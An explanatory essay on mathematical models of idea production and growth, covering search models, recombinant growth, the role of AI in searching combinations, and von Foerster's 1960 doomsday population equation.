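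Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on Bloom and colleagues' article, instead questions whether percentage growth should be the benchmark. The economist Thomas Philippon went further in 2022 and proposed that productivity grows additively, by the same amount each year. An economy that starts at 2% growth would then double its productivity in 50 years, and its growth rate would by then have fallen to 1%. On this view, a falling percentage rate needs no special explanation. Fort and colleagues regard their rising patent response as indirect evidence against additive growth in ideas, though only in a footnote.

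When research is growing exponentially, the idea production function gives additive growth only if λ = 0 and φ = 0, so that neither more researchers nor more knowledge affects the rate of new ideas. A more plausible explanation is a steeper rise in the difficulty of finding ideas. Sandberg describes Rescher's law, which says that the number of first-rate scientific findings grows only with the logarithm of cumulative investment in research, although second-rate findings may keep pace with investment. Under this law, exponentially growing investment produces first-rate findings at a constant rate.

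Those same findings could make productivity grow additively, if each raises it by a fixed amount, or exponentially, if each raises it by a fixed percentage. In the exponential case, the idea production function holds with λ = 1 and a positive β. Erdil and colleagues suggest choosing a measure of progress that should eventually grow exponentially when research does, since the equation is appropriate only for such a measure.

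## Search models: why good ideas become harder to find

The idea production function allows ideas to get harder to find, but it doesn't explain why they would. Search models explain this with little more than chance. In these models, each research attempt draws a technique at random from a distribution of possible techniques, and people use the best one drawn so far.

### Records become rare

If n draws are independent and come from the same continuous distribution, each is equally likely to be the best. The chance that the last one beats all the earlier ones is therefore 1/n, whatever the shape of the distribution. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) gives the example of daily temperatures in Palo Alto. If they were independent draws from an unchanging distribution, the thousandth day would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of setting a record.

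Adding up these chances gives the expected number of records, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/n, which is close to ln n + 0.577. A thousand draws produce about 7.5 records on average and a million produce about 14.4, so the last 999,000 draws bring fewer improvements than the first thousand. *Records in Fractal Stochastic Processes* (2017) gives the variance of this count as about ln n, so most searches of a million draws would produce between 11 and 18 records. After any number of draws, there is an even chance that the same number of further draws will bring no improvement.

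Under Rescher's law, the number of first-rate findings rises only with the logarithm of cumulative research. This follows directly if a first-rate finding is one that beats every earlier finding.

### The best of n draws

How much the best technique improves depends on the upper tail of the distribution, but how often it improves does not. Jones proves that after n draws, the chance that the next draw beats the current best is about 1/n, multiplied by a random factor that averages one. We can therefore estimate a typical value for the best of n draws by finding the level that a single draw exceeds with probability 1/n.

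In a Pareto distribution that starts at 1, a draw exceeds x with probability x^(−θ), and a higher θ means a thinner tail. Setting this probability equal to 1/n gives x = n^(1/θ). In an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, that probability is e^(−x), which gives x = ln n. If every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, it is 1 − x, which gives x = 1 − 1/n.

| Distribution | Best of n | n = 1,000 | n = 1,000,000 | If n grows exponentially |
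|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, θ = 1 | n | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | exponential growth |
| Pareto, θ = 3 | n^(1/3) | 10 | 100 | exponential growth |
| Pareto, θ = 10 | n^(1/10) | 2.0 | 4.0 | exponential growth |
| Exponential | ln n | 6.9 | 13.8 | the same gain every year |
| Uniform, 0 to 1 | 1 − 1/n | 0.999 | 0.999999 | growth stops |

All five searches produce about seven records between the thousandth draw and the millionth, but the records differ in size. On average, a new record beats the old best by the same percentage with a Pareto tail and by the same amount with an exponential tail, however good the old best was, while in the uniform case it removes half the remaining distance to the upper limit. If research grows exponentially, an exponential tail therefore produces the additive growth that Philippon proposed for productivity.

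The tails can be hard to tell apart in practice. Between a thousand and a million draws, the value of the best technique doubles under both the exponential tail and the Pareto tail with θ = 10. They differ clearly only over the next thousandfold increase in draws, when the best value doubles again under the Pareto tail but rises by half under the exponential tail.

### From sugarcane to economic growth

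Economists took up this model after studying plant breeding. *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research* (Evenson and Kislev, 1976) describes a research station in Barbados that selected sugarcane from random crossings. The station released ten important commercial varieties between 1902 and 1912, but only two more by 1939. In 1929 it also began to cross plants deliberately for desired traits, and this programme produced 14 important varieties within ten years. The first five took about 1,800 seedlings each and the next nine about 2,700 each. By then, the older programme was using 13,000 seedlings per important variety.

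These counts show diminishing returns, but weaker ones than record statistics predict. The first five varieties of the new programme came from about 9,000 seedlings and the next nine from about 24,000 more. If each variety had to beat all earlier ones and the draws were independent, those 24,000 seedlings should have produced one or two. Part of the gap probably arises because soils and climates differ, so a new variety could succeed without being the best everywhere. Breeders may also have chosen better parents over time.

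In Evenson and Kislev's model, search ends when the expected gain from another trial falls below the trial's cost. With the exponential tail in the table, the expected gain from one more trial is about 1/n after n trials. If one unit of improvement is worth 10,000 times the cost of a trial, search stops after roughly 10,000 trials. Evenson and Kislev call a technology exhausted at that point, though cheaper trials would make it worth searching again.

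Progress can continue if basic research keeps improving the distribution. If basic research raises every possible yield by the same amount each year and the number of trials stays constant, the yield in use eventually rises by that amount each year too. More trials narrow the gap between basic knowledge and practice but don't change the long-run rate of progress. The model therefore explains why applied research has diminishing returns, but it takes as given the basic research that drives long-run growth.

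The economist Samuel Kortum used the same kind of search to explain growth. *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum 1997) adds patents to the puzzle Jones had raised. US research employment rose sixfold in four decades, while patenting and productivity growth stayed roughly constant. An earlier version, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum 1994), sets out the argument in its simplest form, combining Evenson and Kislev's search with a Pareto tail that Bental and Peled had already used.

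Each researcher has ideas at a constant rate. An idea concerns one product, chosen at random from a fixed set, and its quality is a draw from a distribution that never changes. The researcher gets a patent if the idea is better than every earlier idea for that product. Let R be research per product and S the total of all past research per product, which is also the average number of ideas each product has had. When S is large, about one new idea in S is good enough to patent, so each product receives about R/S patents a year.

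If research grows at a constant rate g (called n in the previous section, but n counts draws here), S eventually approaches R/g, so patents settle at g per product per year. If g is 4.5%, research rises sixfold in forty years while patents stay flat, so patents per researcher fall to a sixth of their old level. Kortum wanted to explain this pattern, and it follows for any continuous distribution of ideas.

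The shape of the tail matters for productivity. A constant flow of patents produces steady percentage growth only if the average patent improves a product by the same percentage however advanced the product already is. Kortum proves that only the Pareto distribution has this property. With a Pareto distribution, the average patent raises the logarithm of productivity by 1/θ, so productivity grows at g/θ. If g is 4.5% and θ is 3, productivity grows by 1.5% a year.

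To translate this into the idea production function, treat W as the best technique, which is roughly S^(1/θ). Since S grows by R each year,

dW/dt = (1/θ)RW^(1−θ)

The returns to research input (λ) are 1, because twice as many researchers make twice as many draws. The knowledge spillover (φ) is 1 − θ, and the difficulty parameter (β) is θ. At θ = 3, φ is −2, the value that Jones took from data on the whole US economy. In this model, a negative φ means only that old ideas set a higher standard for new ones to beat, not that old knowledge gets in the way of research.

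Kortum's θ may need to be much higher than 3. He notes that econometric estimates of 1/θ, based on how productivity responds to the stock of past research, are mostly below 0.1, which implies a θ above 10. Research growing at 4.5% a year would then raise productivity by less than 0.5% a year. With θ that high, industrial research accounts for only 10–20% of observed productivity growth in his model.

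Kurzweil's equations would require a far heavier tail than any in the table. Jones points out that Romer's model, where φ = 1, fits the search framework only with a log-Pareto distribution. In one such distribution, the chance of exceeding x is 1/ln x, so the best of n draws is about e^n. The best of a thousand draws would be about 10⁴³⁴, and if research grew exponentially, the best draw would grow double-exponentially. It is hard to believe that any set of possible techniques has such a distribution. No fixed distribution can produce finite-time blow-up while research stays finite, because the best of finitely many draws is finite.

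### Costs and connected components

In many industries, unit cost falls by roughly the same percentage every time cumulative production doubles. In *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function*, Muth (1986) explains this power law as the result of random search within a fixed set of production methods. His theory also predicts that improvement starts slowly, comes at irregular intervals and eventually stops.

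If costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average cost of the best method after t attempts is 1/(1 + t). Although costs are bounded, performance per dollar, such as computing power per dollar, would keep growing because it is one over the cost. Costs distributed uniformly near zero give performance per dollar a Pareto tail with θ = 1. If the lowest possible cost is above zero, performance per dollar has a limit too. The shape of the tail therefore depends on the units, just as the feedback exponent does.

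*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) extends Muth's model to technologies with many components, building on earlier simulations by Auerswald and colleagues. In the model, changing one component affects d components, including itself. Each attempt changes a randomly chosen component and draws new costs for all d affected components. Engineers keep the change only if the combined cost of those components falls.

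With uniform draws, the chance that d new costs add up to less than the current total C is proportional to C^d. When d = 1, halving the cost makes the next success half as likely. When d = 3, it makes success only an eighth as likely, because three new costs must turn out low together. McNerney and colleagues also include a parameter γ for how hard each component is to improve on its own, which is 1 for uniform draws. They find that cost falls as

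t^(−1/(γd))

Going from a thousand attempts to a million cuts the cost a thousandfold if γd = 1, but only tenfold if γd = 3. At γd = 3, each doubling of attempts lowers cost by about 20%, a common figure in industrial data. Having more components prolongs the slow start but doesn't change the exponent.

For performance per dollar, this is Kortum's equation with γd in place of θ. If attempts are proportional to research, λ is 1 and φ is 1 − γd. The difficulty parameter then depends on how a technology is put together, and a more modular design should improve faster.

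Real components differ in how many others they affect. A component can improve when engineers change it directly or when they change another one that affects it, and in the long run the easiest of these routes sets its pace. The component that improves most slowly then holds back the whole technology. If there is one such bottleneck, cost stays flat for long periods and then drops sharply. If there are several equally slow components, their improvements average out and cost falls more steadily. A sudden drop in cost therefore does not prove that anything fundamental has changed.

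McNerney and colleagues propose testing the model by comparing cost records with engineers' charts of which parts affect which. They did not carry out this test, and it would be difficult because nobody can measure γ independently and the number of attempts has to be guessed from cumulative production, research spending or time.

### Search that builds on what is known

All these models assume that each new attempt is independent of earlier ones, which is false of most research. Engineers, for example, usually modify an existing design.

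Records can be much more common when each value builds on the last than when values are drawn independently. *Universal Record Statistics of Random Walks and Lévy Flights* (Majumdar and Ziff, 2008) studies a random walk, in which every step adds a random amount that is equally likely to be positive or negative. The expected number of records after n steps is about √(4n/π), which is 36 for a thousand steps and 1,128 for a million. Independent draws would give 7.5 and 14.4.

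The effect on growth depends on the size of the steps. If they are percentage changes of constant typical size, the logarithm of the best value found by a random walk rises as √n, and exponentially growing research produces double-exponential growth. Researchers should do better than a random walk because they can return to the best design after a failure instead of continuing from the failed one. Half of all attempts then succeed, and each success brings the same average percentage gain, so W grows exponentially with the number of attempts, as in Romer's equation with λ = φ = 1.

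Kortum's result therefore depends heavily on the assumption of independence. But the alternative, in which attempts are made relative to the current design, assumes that a percentage gain is as easy to find in a mature design as in a crude one. The Barbados breeders needed 50% more seedlings per variety within a decade, even with deliberate crossing. McNerney and colleagues accept that making attempts relative to the current design could change their predictions. Some evidence also suggests that people differ in how they build on failure. *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (2019) finds that search models explain the power-law improvement over repeated attempts, but not why the attempts split into two groups that follow diverging paths.

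Researchers can also use theory to decide where to look. Deliberate crossing in Barbados needed only a fifth to a seventh as many seedlings per variety as selection from random crossings. On its own, such a gain works like a one-off rise in the number of researchers. If each researcher becomes five times as effective and θ = 3, productivity eventually becomes 71% higher than it would otherwise have been. Guidance from theory changes the growth law only if it keeps improving as knowledge accumulates.

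The more serious objection is that knowledge can change the distribution itself. Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, criticize Muth's model and its successors for leaving out the exchange between science and technology. The hybridization of corn, for example, gave breeders in each region a new way to develop varieties suited to local conditions. Evenson and Kislev (2005) recall that the economist Zvi Griliches called it the "invention of a method of invention" for this reason.

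*Innovation as a search process*, a set of lecture notes on Kortum's model, shows how much growth can depend on the distribution of new ideas. With a fixed Pareto distribution and a constant number of researchers, growth fades to zero. Suppose instead that the worst possible new idea improves in proportion to the best existing technique. If it is always half as good as the best and θ = 3, one idea in eight is an improvement, however advanced the technology becomes. A constant number of researchers then produces constant percentage growth, so φ = 1.

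If the worst new idea improves as W^s, then φ = 1 − θ(1 − s). Kortum's model without spillovers has s = 0 and the lecture notes have s = 1, but s can also lie in between. With θ = 3 and s = 1/2, φ is −0.5, so growth still depends on more and more research. If s stayed above 1, the worst new idea would eventually be better than the best existing technique, and every attempt would succeed. Evenson and Kislev remark that this should be rare, since people quickly take up such easy gains.

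Computer chips are a good reason to think that s is sometimes well above zero. Bloom and colleagues' data imply a β of about 0.2 for chip density. If engineers had been searching a fixed distribution, θ would also have to be 0.2, and one random design in a thousand would have to pack in at least 10¹⁵ times as many transistors as the worst one. It is much easier to believe that each generation of chips gave engineers a better set of designs to search.

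Kortum's 1997 model allows for such spillovers, but Kortum argues that if they had been too strong, patents per researcher would not have fallen. In the version with W^s, that fall rules out s = 1, because patents would then have risen sixfold, as research employment did. But s could still be above zero, because patents level off in the long run for any s below 1.

### Evidence on the tail

Direct evidence on the distribution of ideas is scarce. Kortum cites a 1965 study by Scherer that fitted a Pareto distribution to the value of patents, but the study measured their value to their owners, while Kortum's model concerns their value to everyone. Patent data also leave out failures, which the model's distribution must include.

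Jones is uneasy about assuming a Pareto tail. Economists have explained the Pareto distributions of city sizes, incomes and wealth as results of growth, so it seems odd to have to assume one to explain growth. He proposes testing the tail by counting valuable new ideas. In Kortum's model, with its Pareto tail, the average idea brings a constant percentage gain, so 40,000 new ideas in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985 could sustain the same percentage growth. With a thin tail, such as that of an exponential distribution, successive ideas bring smaller and smaller percentage gains, so steady growth needs an exponentially rising number of them.

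The annual numbers of patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications have all risen substantially, which Jones takes as support for thin tails. The rise counts against the simplest version of Kortum's model, but less clearly against the Pareto tail. Kortum's flat patent series excluded inventions first patented abroad, and he says that counting every patent granted in the United States would have produced a clear upward trend. His model also keeps the number of products fixed, and patents would grow if that number grew. Stronger spillovers or a greater tendency to patent could also raise the number of patents.

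Firm sizes provide a more indirect test. Marginal Revolution's *Economic growth and the rise of large firms* (2026) quotes a forthcoming article by Zhang Chen, in which the search for ideas determines both economic growth and the sizes of firms. In this model, the largest firms become more dominant over time, while a firm's growth rate doesn't depend on its size. Chen reports that, under common assumptions, no other model in a general class of search models fits both patterns. This result helps to choose between kinds of search, but it doesn't directly show how good the undiscovered ideas are.

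If the tail is thin, steady percentage growth requires the number of draws to grow much faster than exponentially. Jones argues that it can grow that fast, because researchers can combine existing ideas in an enormous number of ways.

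## Recombination: when ideas multiply by being combined

A set of n ideas contains n(n−1)/2 pairs and 2^n subsets, counting the empty subset and the single ideas. Ten ideas give 45 pairs and 1,024 subsets, and a hundred give 4,950 pairs and about 10³⁰ subsets. Each new idea doubles the number of subsets, so if the number of ideas grows exponentially, the number of subsets grows double-exponentially. Jones repeats Romer's observation that the ingredients of a children's chemistry set can form more distinct mixtures than there are atoms in the universe.

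This is probably the strongest intuitive case for explosive growth, because it needs nothing more than a fixed success rate. Suppose that one pair in a thousand yields a new idea each year:

dn/dt = 0.001 × n(n−1)/2

For large n, this is a feedback exponent of 2. Under the formula, a society that starts with 100 ideas gets about five more in the first year and has infinitely many after 20 years. If only one pair in a million yields an idea, the number still becomes infinite, but after 20,000 years. Allowing combinations of more than two ideas shortens the time.

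The equation leaves out the work of finding out which combinations are any good.

### Weitzman's processing limit

In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman built a growth model in which new ideas come from combining old ones, much as a research station crosses plant varieties. He concluded that our ability to turn potential ideas into usable ones ultimately limits growth, because potential ideas are abundant.

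A small model shows why. Let C be the number of untried combinations and R the year's research input, spread evenly so that each combination gets R/C. Let p(x) be the chance that a combination yields a usable idea when researchers spend x on it, with p(0) = 0. The number of new ideas per year is then

C × p(R/C)

For example, suppose R is 1,000 and p(x) = 0.01(1 − e^(−x)), so that even with unlimited spending only one combination in a hundred succeeds.

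| Combinations available | Spending on each | New ideas per year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 6.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 10.0 |

At first, ten times as many combinations produce about six times as many ideas. But the last hundredfold increase produces only 5% more, because it leaves a hundredth as much money for each combination. When C is very large, p(R/C) is close to p′(0)R/C, where p′(0) is the slope of p at zero. Multiplying by C then gives the number of new ideas as about p′(0)R, or 0.01R in the example, which doesn't depend on C.

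If we measure knowledge by the number of ideas, this is the idea production function with λ = 1 and φ = 0. A constant amount of research produces the same number of new ideas every year, so the percentage growth rate falls. If research rises in proportion to knowledge, because society spends a fixed share of a growing income on it, growth is exponential. Both results hold whether the supply of combinations grows as n² or as 2^n. *Endogenous Recombinant Growth* (Tsur and Zemel, 2006) extends Weitzman's framework so that the model also determines how much goes into research.

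The cancellation depends on how productive very cheap tests are. If p(x) were proportional to √x, spreading a little money over many combinations would be productive enough to make the number of new ideas proportional to √(RC). Constant research would then produce exponential growth with pairs and finite-time blow-up with subsets. The cancellation therefore requires that the cost of finding a good idea stay above some minimum, however many combinations there are. That seems reasonable when each test means growing a plant or making a compound, but less obvious when a researcher can reject a bad combination at a glance.

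### Jones's recipes

Jones was disappointed that combinations played almost no part in determining the growth rate in Weitzman's model. They do help determine it in Jones's own model, because only the best combination counts.

Suppose an economy has n ingredients and any subset of them is a recipe, so there are 2^n recipes. Each recipe's productivity is an independent draw from one fixed distribution, and producers use the best recipe. If the distribution is exponential with a mean of 1, the best of 2^n draws is close to ln(2^n) = n ln 2, or about 0.69n.

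Productivity rises only in proportion to the number of ingredients, even though the number of recipes grows exponentially. One more ingredient doubles the number of recipes, and with an exponential tail each doubling of the draws raises the best draw by the same amount, about 0.69. The ten-thousandth ingredient therefore adds as much to productivity as the tenth, and if the number of ingredients grows by 2% a year, so does productivity. As in the previous section, the best draw from a thin-tailed distribution rises only with the logarithm of the number of draws, and here that logarithm exactly cancels the exponential in 2^n.

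Researchers add ingredients according to an equation that has the same form as the idea production function:

dn/dt = δR^λn^φ

Here φ is below 1 and describes how easily researchers process further ingredients. When research grows at rate g, the number of ingredients eventually grows at rate λg/(1 − φ), and so does productivity. If λ = 1 and φ = 0, a constant number of researchers raises productivity by the same amount every year.

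Other tails give different results. The table shows a typical value for the best recipe, which is the level a single draw exceeds with probability 1/2^n.

| Distribution of recipes | Best, n = 100 | Best, n = 200 | Productivity when n grows exponentially at rate r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gompertz | 4.3 | 4.9 | rises by the same amount every year |
| Normal | 11.5 | 16.4 | exponential growth at r/2 |
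| Exponential | 69 | 139 | exponential growth at r |
| Lognormal | 97,000 | 14 million | double-exponential growth |
| Pareto, θ = 3 | 1.1 × 10¹⁰ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | double-exponential growth |

The Gompertz distribution, which demographers use for human lifespans, has an even thinner tail than the normal distribution. A lognormal variable is one whose logarithm is normally distributed.

The model thus produces Kurzweil's growth law when the draws are lognormal, meaning that they are percentage improvements that follow a normal curve. The growth rate then rises by about 41% every time the number of ingredients doubles. Jones calls this result "perhaps slightly surprising", because many people would consider the lognormal distribution thin-tailed. He proves that steady exponential growth requires a particular class of tails, which includes the normal and the exponential. Economists therefore don't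 have to assume a Pareto tail, but they still have to assume something about the tail, and a modest change in that assumption turns ordinary exponential growth into double-exponential growth.

When recipes are drawn from a thin-tailed distribution, the percentage gap between the best and the second best shrinks as n grows. In the model, productivity differences between firms should therefore shrink too, along with the markups that leading firms can charge over cost. Jones says that this does not match the facts about markups, and that the model needs a separate theory of why firms differ.

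### The adjacent possible

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman uses "the adjacent possible" for whatever could arise next, given what exists now. Before anyone had built a rocket, for instance, nobody could have built a space shuttle. The corresponding equation, often called the TAP equation after the theory of the adjacent possible, counts the combinations directly. In the form studied by Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), in *The TAP equation*, the number of items n changes from one step to the next by

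n(t+1) = (1 − μ)n(t) + Σ α_i × (number of ways to choose i of the n(t) items)

The sum runs over all combination sizes i from 2 upwards. Each combination of i items yields a new item with probability α_i, and existing items disappear at rate μ. If α_i equals α for every size and nothing disappears, each step adds α(2^n − n − 1) items.

The table shows a run that starts with ten items and α = 0.0001, so one combination in ten thousand succeeds at each step. The equation allows fractions of an item. In the last column, testing capacity limits new items to one per step.

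| Step | Combinations available, no limit | Items, no limit | Items, at most one new per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,013 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 1,534 | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| 10 | 3,063 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| 14 | 11,249 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| 15 | 24,547 | 14.6 | 14.5 |
| 16 | 135,000 | 17.0 | 15.5 |
| 17 | 1.5 billion | 30.5 | 16.5 |
| 18 | a 46,000-digit number | 152,000 | 17.5 |
| 19 | – | a 46,000-digit number | 18.5 |

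The number of items barely grows for fourteen steps, but five steps later it has 46,000 digits. This is because each new item at least doubles the number of combinations, so the next item takes at most half as long to arrive. At the starting rate the first new item takes about ten steps, so the total wait for all later items is at most 10 + 5 + 2.5 + …, or about 20 steps. In continuous time the number therefore reaches infinity within about 20 steps. In discrete steps it always stays finite, because each step can add only finitely many items.

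In *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019) proved that if existing items combine at random moments to produce new ones, and none disappear, the number of items becomes infinite in finite time with probability 1. This explosion occurs even if items combine only in pairs, but growth is exponential if each new item comes from a single existing one. In one example that starts with ten items, the explosion comes after 242 units of time on average, with a standard deviation of 12. When they let items disappear at a rate of 1% per unit of time, seven of ten simulated runs exploded and three died out.

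Making large combinations harder delays the explosion but doesn't prevent it. Cortês and colleagues started with two items and divided a combination's chance of success by a constant factor for each additional item it contained. The explosion took 18 steps with a factor of 10, 144 with a factor of 100 and 1,392 with a factor of 1,000. Losses either eliminate all the items or soon become negligible. In another case, where the critical loss rate was 0.5% per step, a rate of 0.4999% only delayed the explosion from step 85 to step 686.

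In a variant where single items often give rise to improved versions of themselves, growth is exponential at first instead of flat. Cortês and colleagues show a run that grows by 1% per step for about 210 steps and then explodes, with essentially no warning in the earlier curve. As in Moravec's model, steady growth is therefore no evidence against an imminent explosion, which also makes the equation hard to refute.

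### Who tests the combinations?

In Weitzman's model, processing each potential idea costs money, and the budget determines how many ideas people can use. In Jones's model, researchers spend resources on each ingredient and learn the productivity of every recipe it makes possible. The adjacent-possible equation has no researchers, but Steel and colleagues say that its constants α_i reflect how hard it is to find and test useful combinations. Because the α_i are constant, society examines the same fraction of all combinations at every step, whether there are a thousand or 10³⁰. The equation therefore assumes that testing capacity grows as fast as the number of combinations, so testing is never a constraint.

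The last column of the table shows that a limit of one new item per step changes nothing until step 14, then makes growth linear instead of explosive. If testing capacity grew in proportion to the number of items, growth would be exponential. Cortês and colleagues mention that the number of inventors may limit how many inventions people can generate and test, but leave this for future work. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024), which uses the adjacent possible to explain hyperbolic growth in nature, also warns that the idea of a singularity must be applied carefully to real systems, which are discrete and finite.

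Jones's model is harder to judge. It limits the number of ingredients researchers can process, but adding a 101st ingredient creates about 10³⁰ new recipes. If each of the eight billion people on Earth tested one recipe per second, testing the new ones would take about five trillion years.

Jones replies that only good recipes take time to evaluate. He recalls that when Romer presented such calculations, the economist George Akerlof remarked that most combinations must be like chicken ice cream, which a cook can reject without tasting. Chess grandmasters likewise ignore most lines of play and often find the move that a computer chooses after searching billions of positions per second. With λ = 1 and φ = 0, the number of recipes per researcher that beat all earlier ones stays constant from year to year, so researchers would have time to evaluate those recipes if they could skip the rest.

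But this reply conflicts with the way Jones derives his result. A grandmaster can ignore a line because it resembles others that turned out badly. In the model, each recipe's productivity is an independent draw, so researchers cannot use what they know about other recipes to recognise a bad one in advance. Jones leaves correlation between similar recipes to further work, and expects the result to survive if the correlation fades quickly as recipes become less alike. However, the faster it fades, the less experience helps researchers to choose.

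If each recipe instead takes a fixed amount of research to test, the number of draws is proportional to cumulative research and no longer depends on 2^n. The model then becomes Kortum's, which needs a Pareto tail for exponential growth. Combinations can replace the Pareto tail only if researchers can screen vast numbers of recipes with almost no effort.

### Evidence from patents

Inventors do combine existing technologies. According to a 2013 study by Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas that Jones cites, the share of US patents based on a new combination of existing technologies rose from 50% in the nineteenth century to more than 75% in recent decades. More than 80% of all technologies ever developed still appear in new patents. This supports the idea of recombination, but it doesn't show that the number of possible combinations determines how fast new ideas arrive.

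Patent counts offer a rough test of that. Kortum set out to explain a flat series, in which American inventors received about as many patents in 1985 as in 1915. The stock of inventions available for combination grew by millions over those seventy years, so the annual number of patents should have risen steeply if a fixed share of all pairs had produced new ones. The annual total including foreign inventors did rise, reaching 390,000 in 2019, but research employment also grew severalfold.

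The rise that Jones takes as support for thin tails appears in most fields. Between 1950 and 1990, patenting grew in 121 of 129 technology classes, and the weighted average growth across all classes was 3.6% a year. Annual counts of academic publications have grown by 3.3% to 4.4% a year since 1970, depending on the database. Breakthrough patents, identified by computer analysis of their text, rose more than 20-fold over the twentieth century, but were roughly flat from 1950 to 1980 and then rose about eightfold by 2002.

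These figures can't distinguish Jones's model from Weitzman's, because in both, new ideas rise in proportion to research when λ = 1 and φ = 0. Telling the models apart would require knowing how many combinations researchers considered and rejected, which patents do not record.

There is more direct evidence that processing has become harder. Jones cites studies showing that research teams have grown and patents now combine more technologies, and he suggests that larger teams may be necessary to evaluate the best recipes. Another economist, Benjamin Jones, calls the underlying problem the burden of knowledge. As the stock of knowledge grows, each researcher can master a smaller share of it.

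The adjacent-possible equation has only loose support for the world economy. Steel and colleagues compare their curve with the number of kinds of human tools, which rose from perhaps a dozen 2.6 million years ago to billions today, and with world output over two thousand years. They claim only a qualitative match and acknowledge that an ordinary growth process would produce a similar curve if outside events had raised its growth rate during the past century or two.

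### AI as a searcher of combinations

If testing is the bottleneck, a tool that predicts which combinations will work could matter a great deal. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2019), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, built a model of this. Each researcher has access to W^φ ideas, with φ between 0 and 1, so the share of all knowledge that one person can use falls as knowledge grows. Those ideas allow 2^(W^φ) combinations. The production of new knowledge is

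dW/dt = δR^λ × (2^(qW^φ) − 1)/q

The parameter q, between 0 and 1, measures how well researchers can search the space. When q = 0.1 and the number of combinations is large, doubling that number raises discoveries by about 7%. As q approaches zero with W held fixed, the right-hand side approaches δ(ln 2)R^λW^φ, which is the idea production function again.

The case q = 0 is like a researcher who starts from a working design and changes one component at a time. With a hundred components, each either present or absent, there are only a hundred such changes to try, out of 10³⁰ possible designs. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that deep learning, the technique behind most recent advances in AI, raises q by letting researchers search beyond these single-component changes.

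Even a small q has large effects. Let φ = 1/2 and W = 10,000, so that each researcher can use 100 ideas. With q = 0.1, researchers make about 150 times as many discoveries as with q = 0. This ratio rises to about 76,000 when knowledge has quadrupled and each researcher can use 200 ideas. Agrawal and colleagues show that with any constant q above zero, the growth rate eventually rises without bound. By Osgood's test, knowledge becomes infinite in finite time, even with constant research.

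They avoid this outcome by assuming that q falls to zero as knowledge accumulates, because the growing number of combinations eventually overwhelms any search technology. They make this assumption partly because unbounded growth rates would make the model break down, which is a version of Kurzweil's objection to infinity. Under this assumption, a better AI system speeds up growth for a while but leaves the long-run rate unchanged. But the assumption is too weak, because q could fall to zero too slowly. If φ = 1/2 and q falls as W^(−1/4), for example, qW^φ still rises as W^(1/4) and the blow-up remains. To restore the idea production function, q must fall at least as fast as 1/W^φ, and nobody has measured whether it does.

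AI that helps researchers find existing knowledge raises φ instead. When research grows at rate g and q has fallen away, long-run growth is λg/(1 − φ), so raising φ from 0.5 to 0.6 permanently increases it by a quarter. Agrawal and colleagues place search engines for scientific papers in this group. They place software that predicts which molecules could become drugs in the other group, which may not change the long-run growth rate in this model. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, attributes economists' very different conclusions about AI and discovery to their assumptions about how knowledge is produced.

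Prediction also leaves some testing to do. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, describe innovation as a sequence of costly tests, with a predictive model used to choose which combinations to test first. Suppose such a model raises the share of tested compounds that work from one in 10,000 to one in 100. In Weitzman's framework, the same research budget then yields a hundred times as many new ideas, but their number still rises only in proportion to the budget. Like the theory that guided the Barbados breeders, the model brings a one-off gain and leaves the growth law unchanged. The law could change if machines took over the testing and so made the cost of testing depend on knowledge. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl find in *Superhuman Science* that better prediction can increase or decrease the demand for later tests, depending on the type of innovation.

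## The 1960 doomsday equation

The best-known example of finite-time blow-up is a model of human population. On 4 November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two of his students at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. They fitted a hyperbola to about two thousand years of world population, and the title gives the day on which their formula reaches infinity.

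### Competitors and coalitions

If births and deaths per person never change, a population grows exponentially. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows this growth, so the growth rate falls linearly as the population, P, rises. This gives the S-shaped logistic curve, which describes fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in petri dishes reasonably well, because more of them compete for the same food as their numbers grow.

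Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot thought people might be different because they communicate. Creatures that communicate poorly can only compete with one another, but people form coalitions. In the extreme case humanity becomes a single player in a two-player game against nature, and a larger coalition may be better at finding food and fending off hazards. The growth rate would then rise with population. They let it rise as some power of P, which gives the feedback equation with people in place of knowledge:

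dP/dt = kP^a

They called the growth rate's dependence on population weak, but the data gave a = 2.01, which makes the growth rate almost exactly proportional to population. It rises by about half a percentage point for every additional billion people.

With a set to exactly 2, the growth rate is kP. As in the strong hyperbola for knowledge, 1/P then falls by the same amount, k, every year, and if it reaches zero in year T, then

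P = 1/(k(T − t))

Population is inversely proportional to the time left before T. It doubles every time half the remaining years have passed.

### Twenty-four estimates and a date

The three collected 24 estimates of world population from encyclopaedias, almanacs and demographic studies, ranging from the time of Christ to 1958, and dropped any that seemed merely to repeat another source. Least squares, the standard method of curve fitting, gave

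P = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

The quoted uncertainty is ±5.5 years for the date, 8% for the constant and 0.009 for the exponent. The population estimates typically differ from the curve by about 7%. In the fitted date, 0.87 of a year corresponds to mid-November, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, but the eleven-year range would have allowed many other days.

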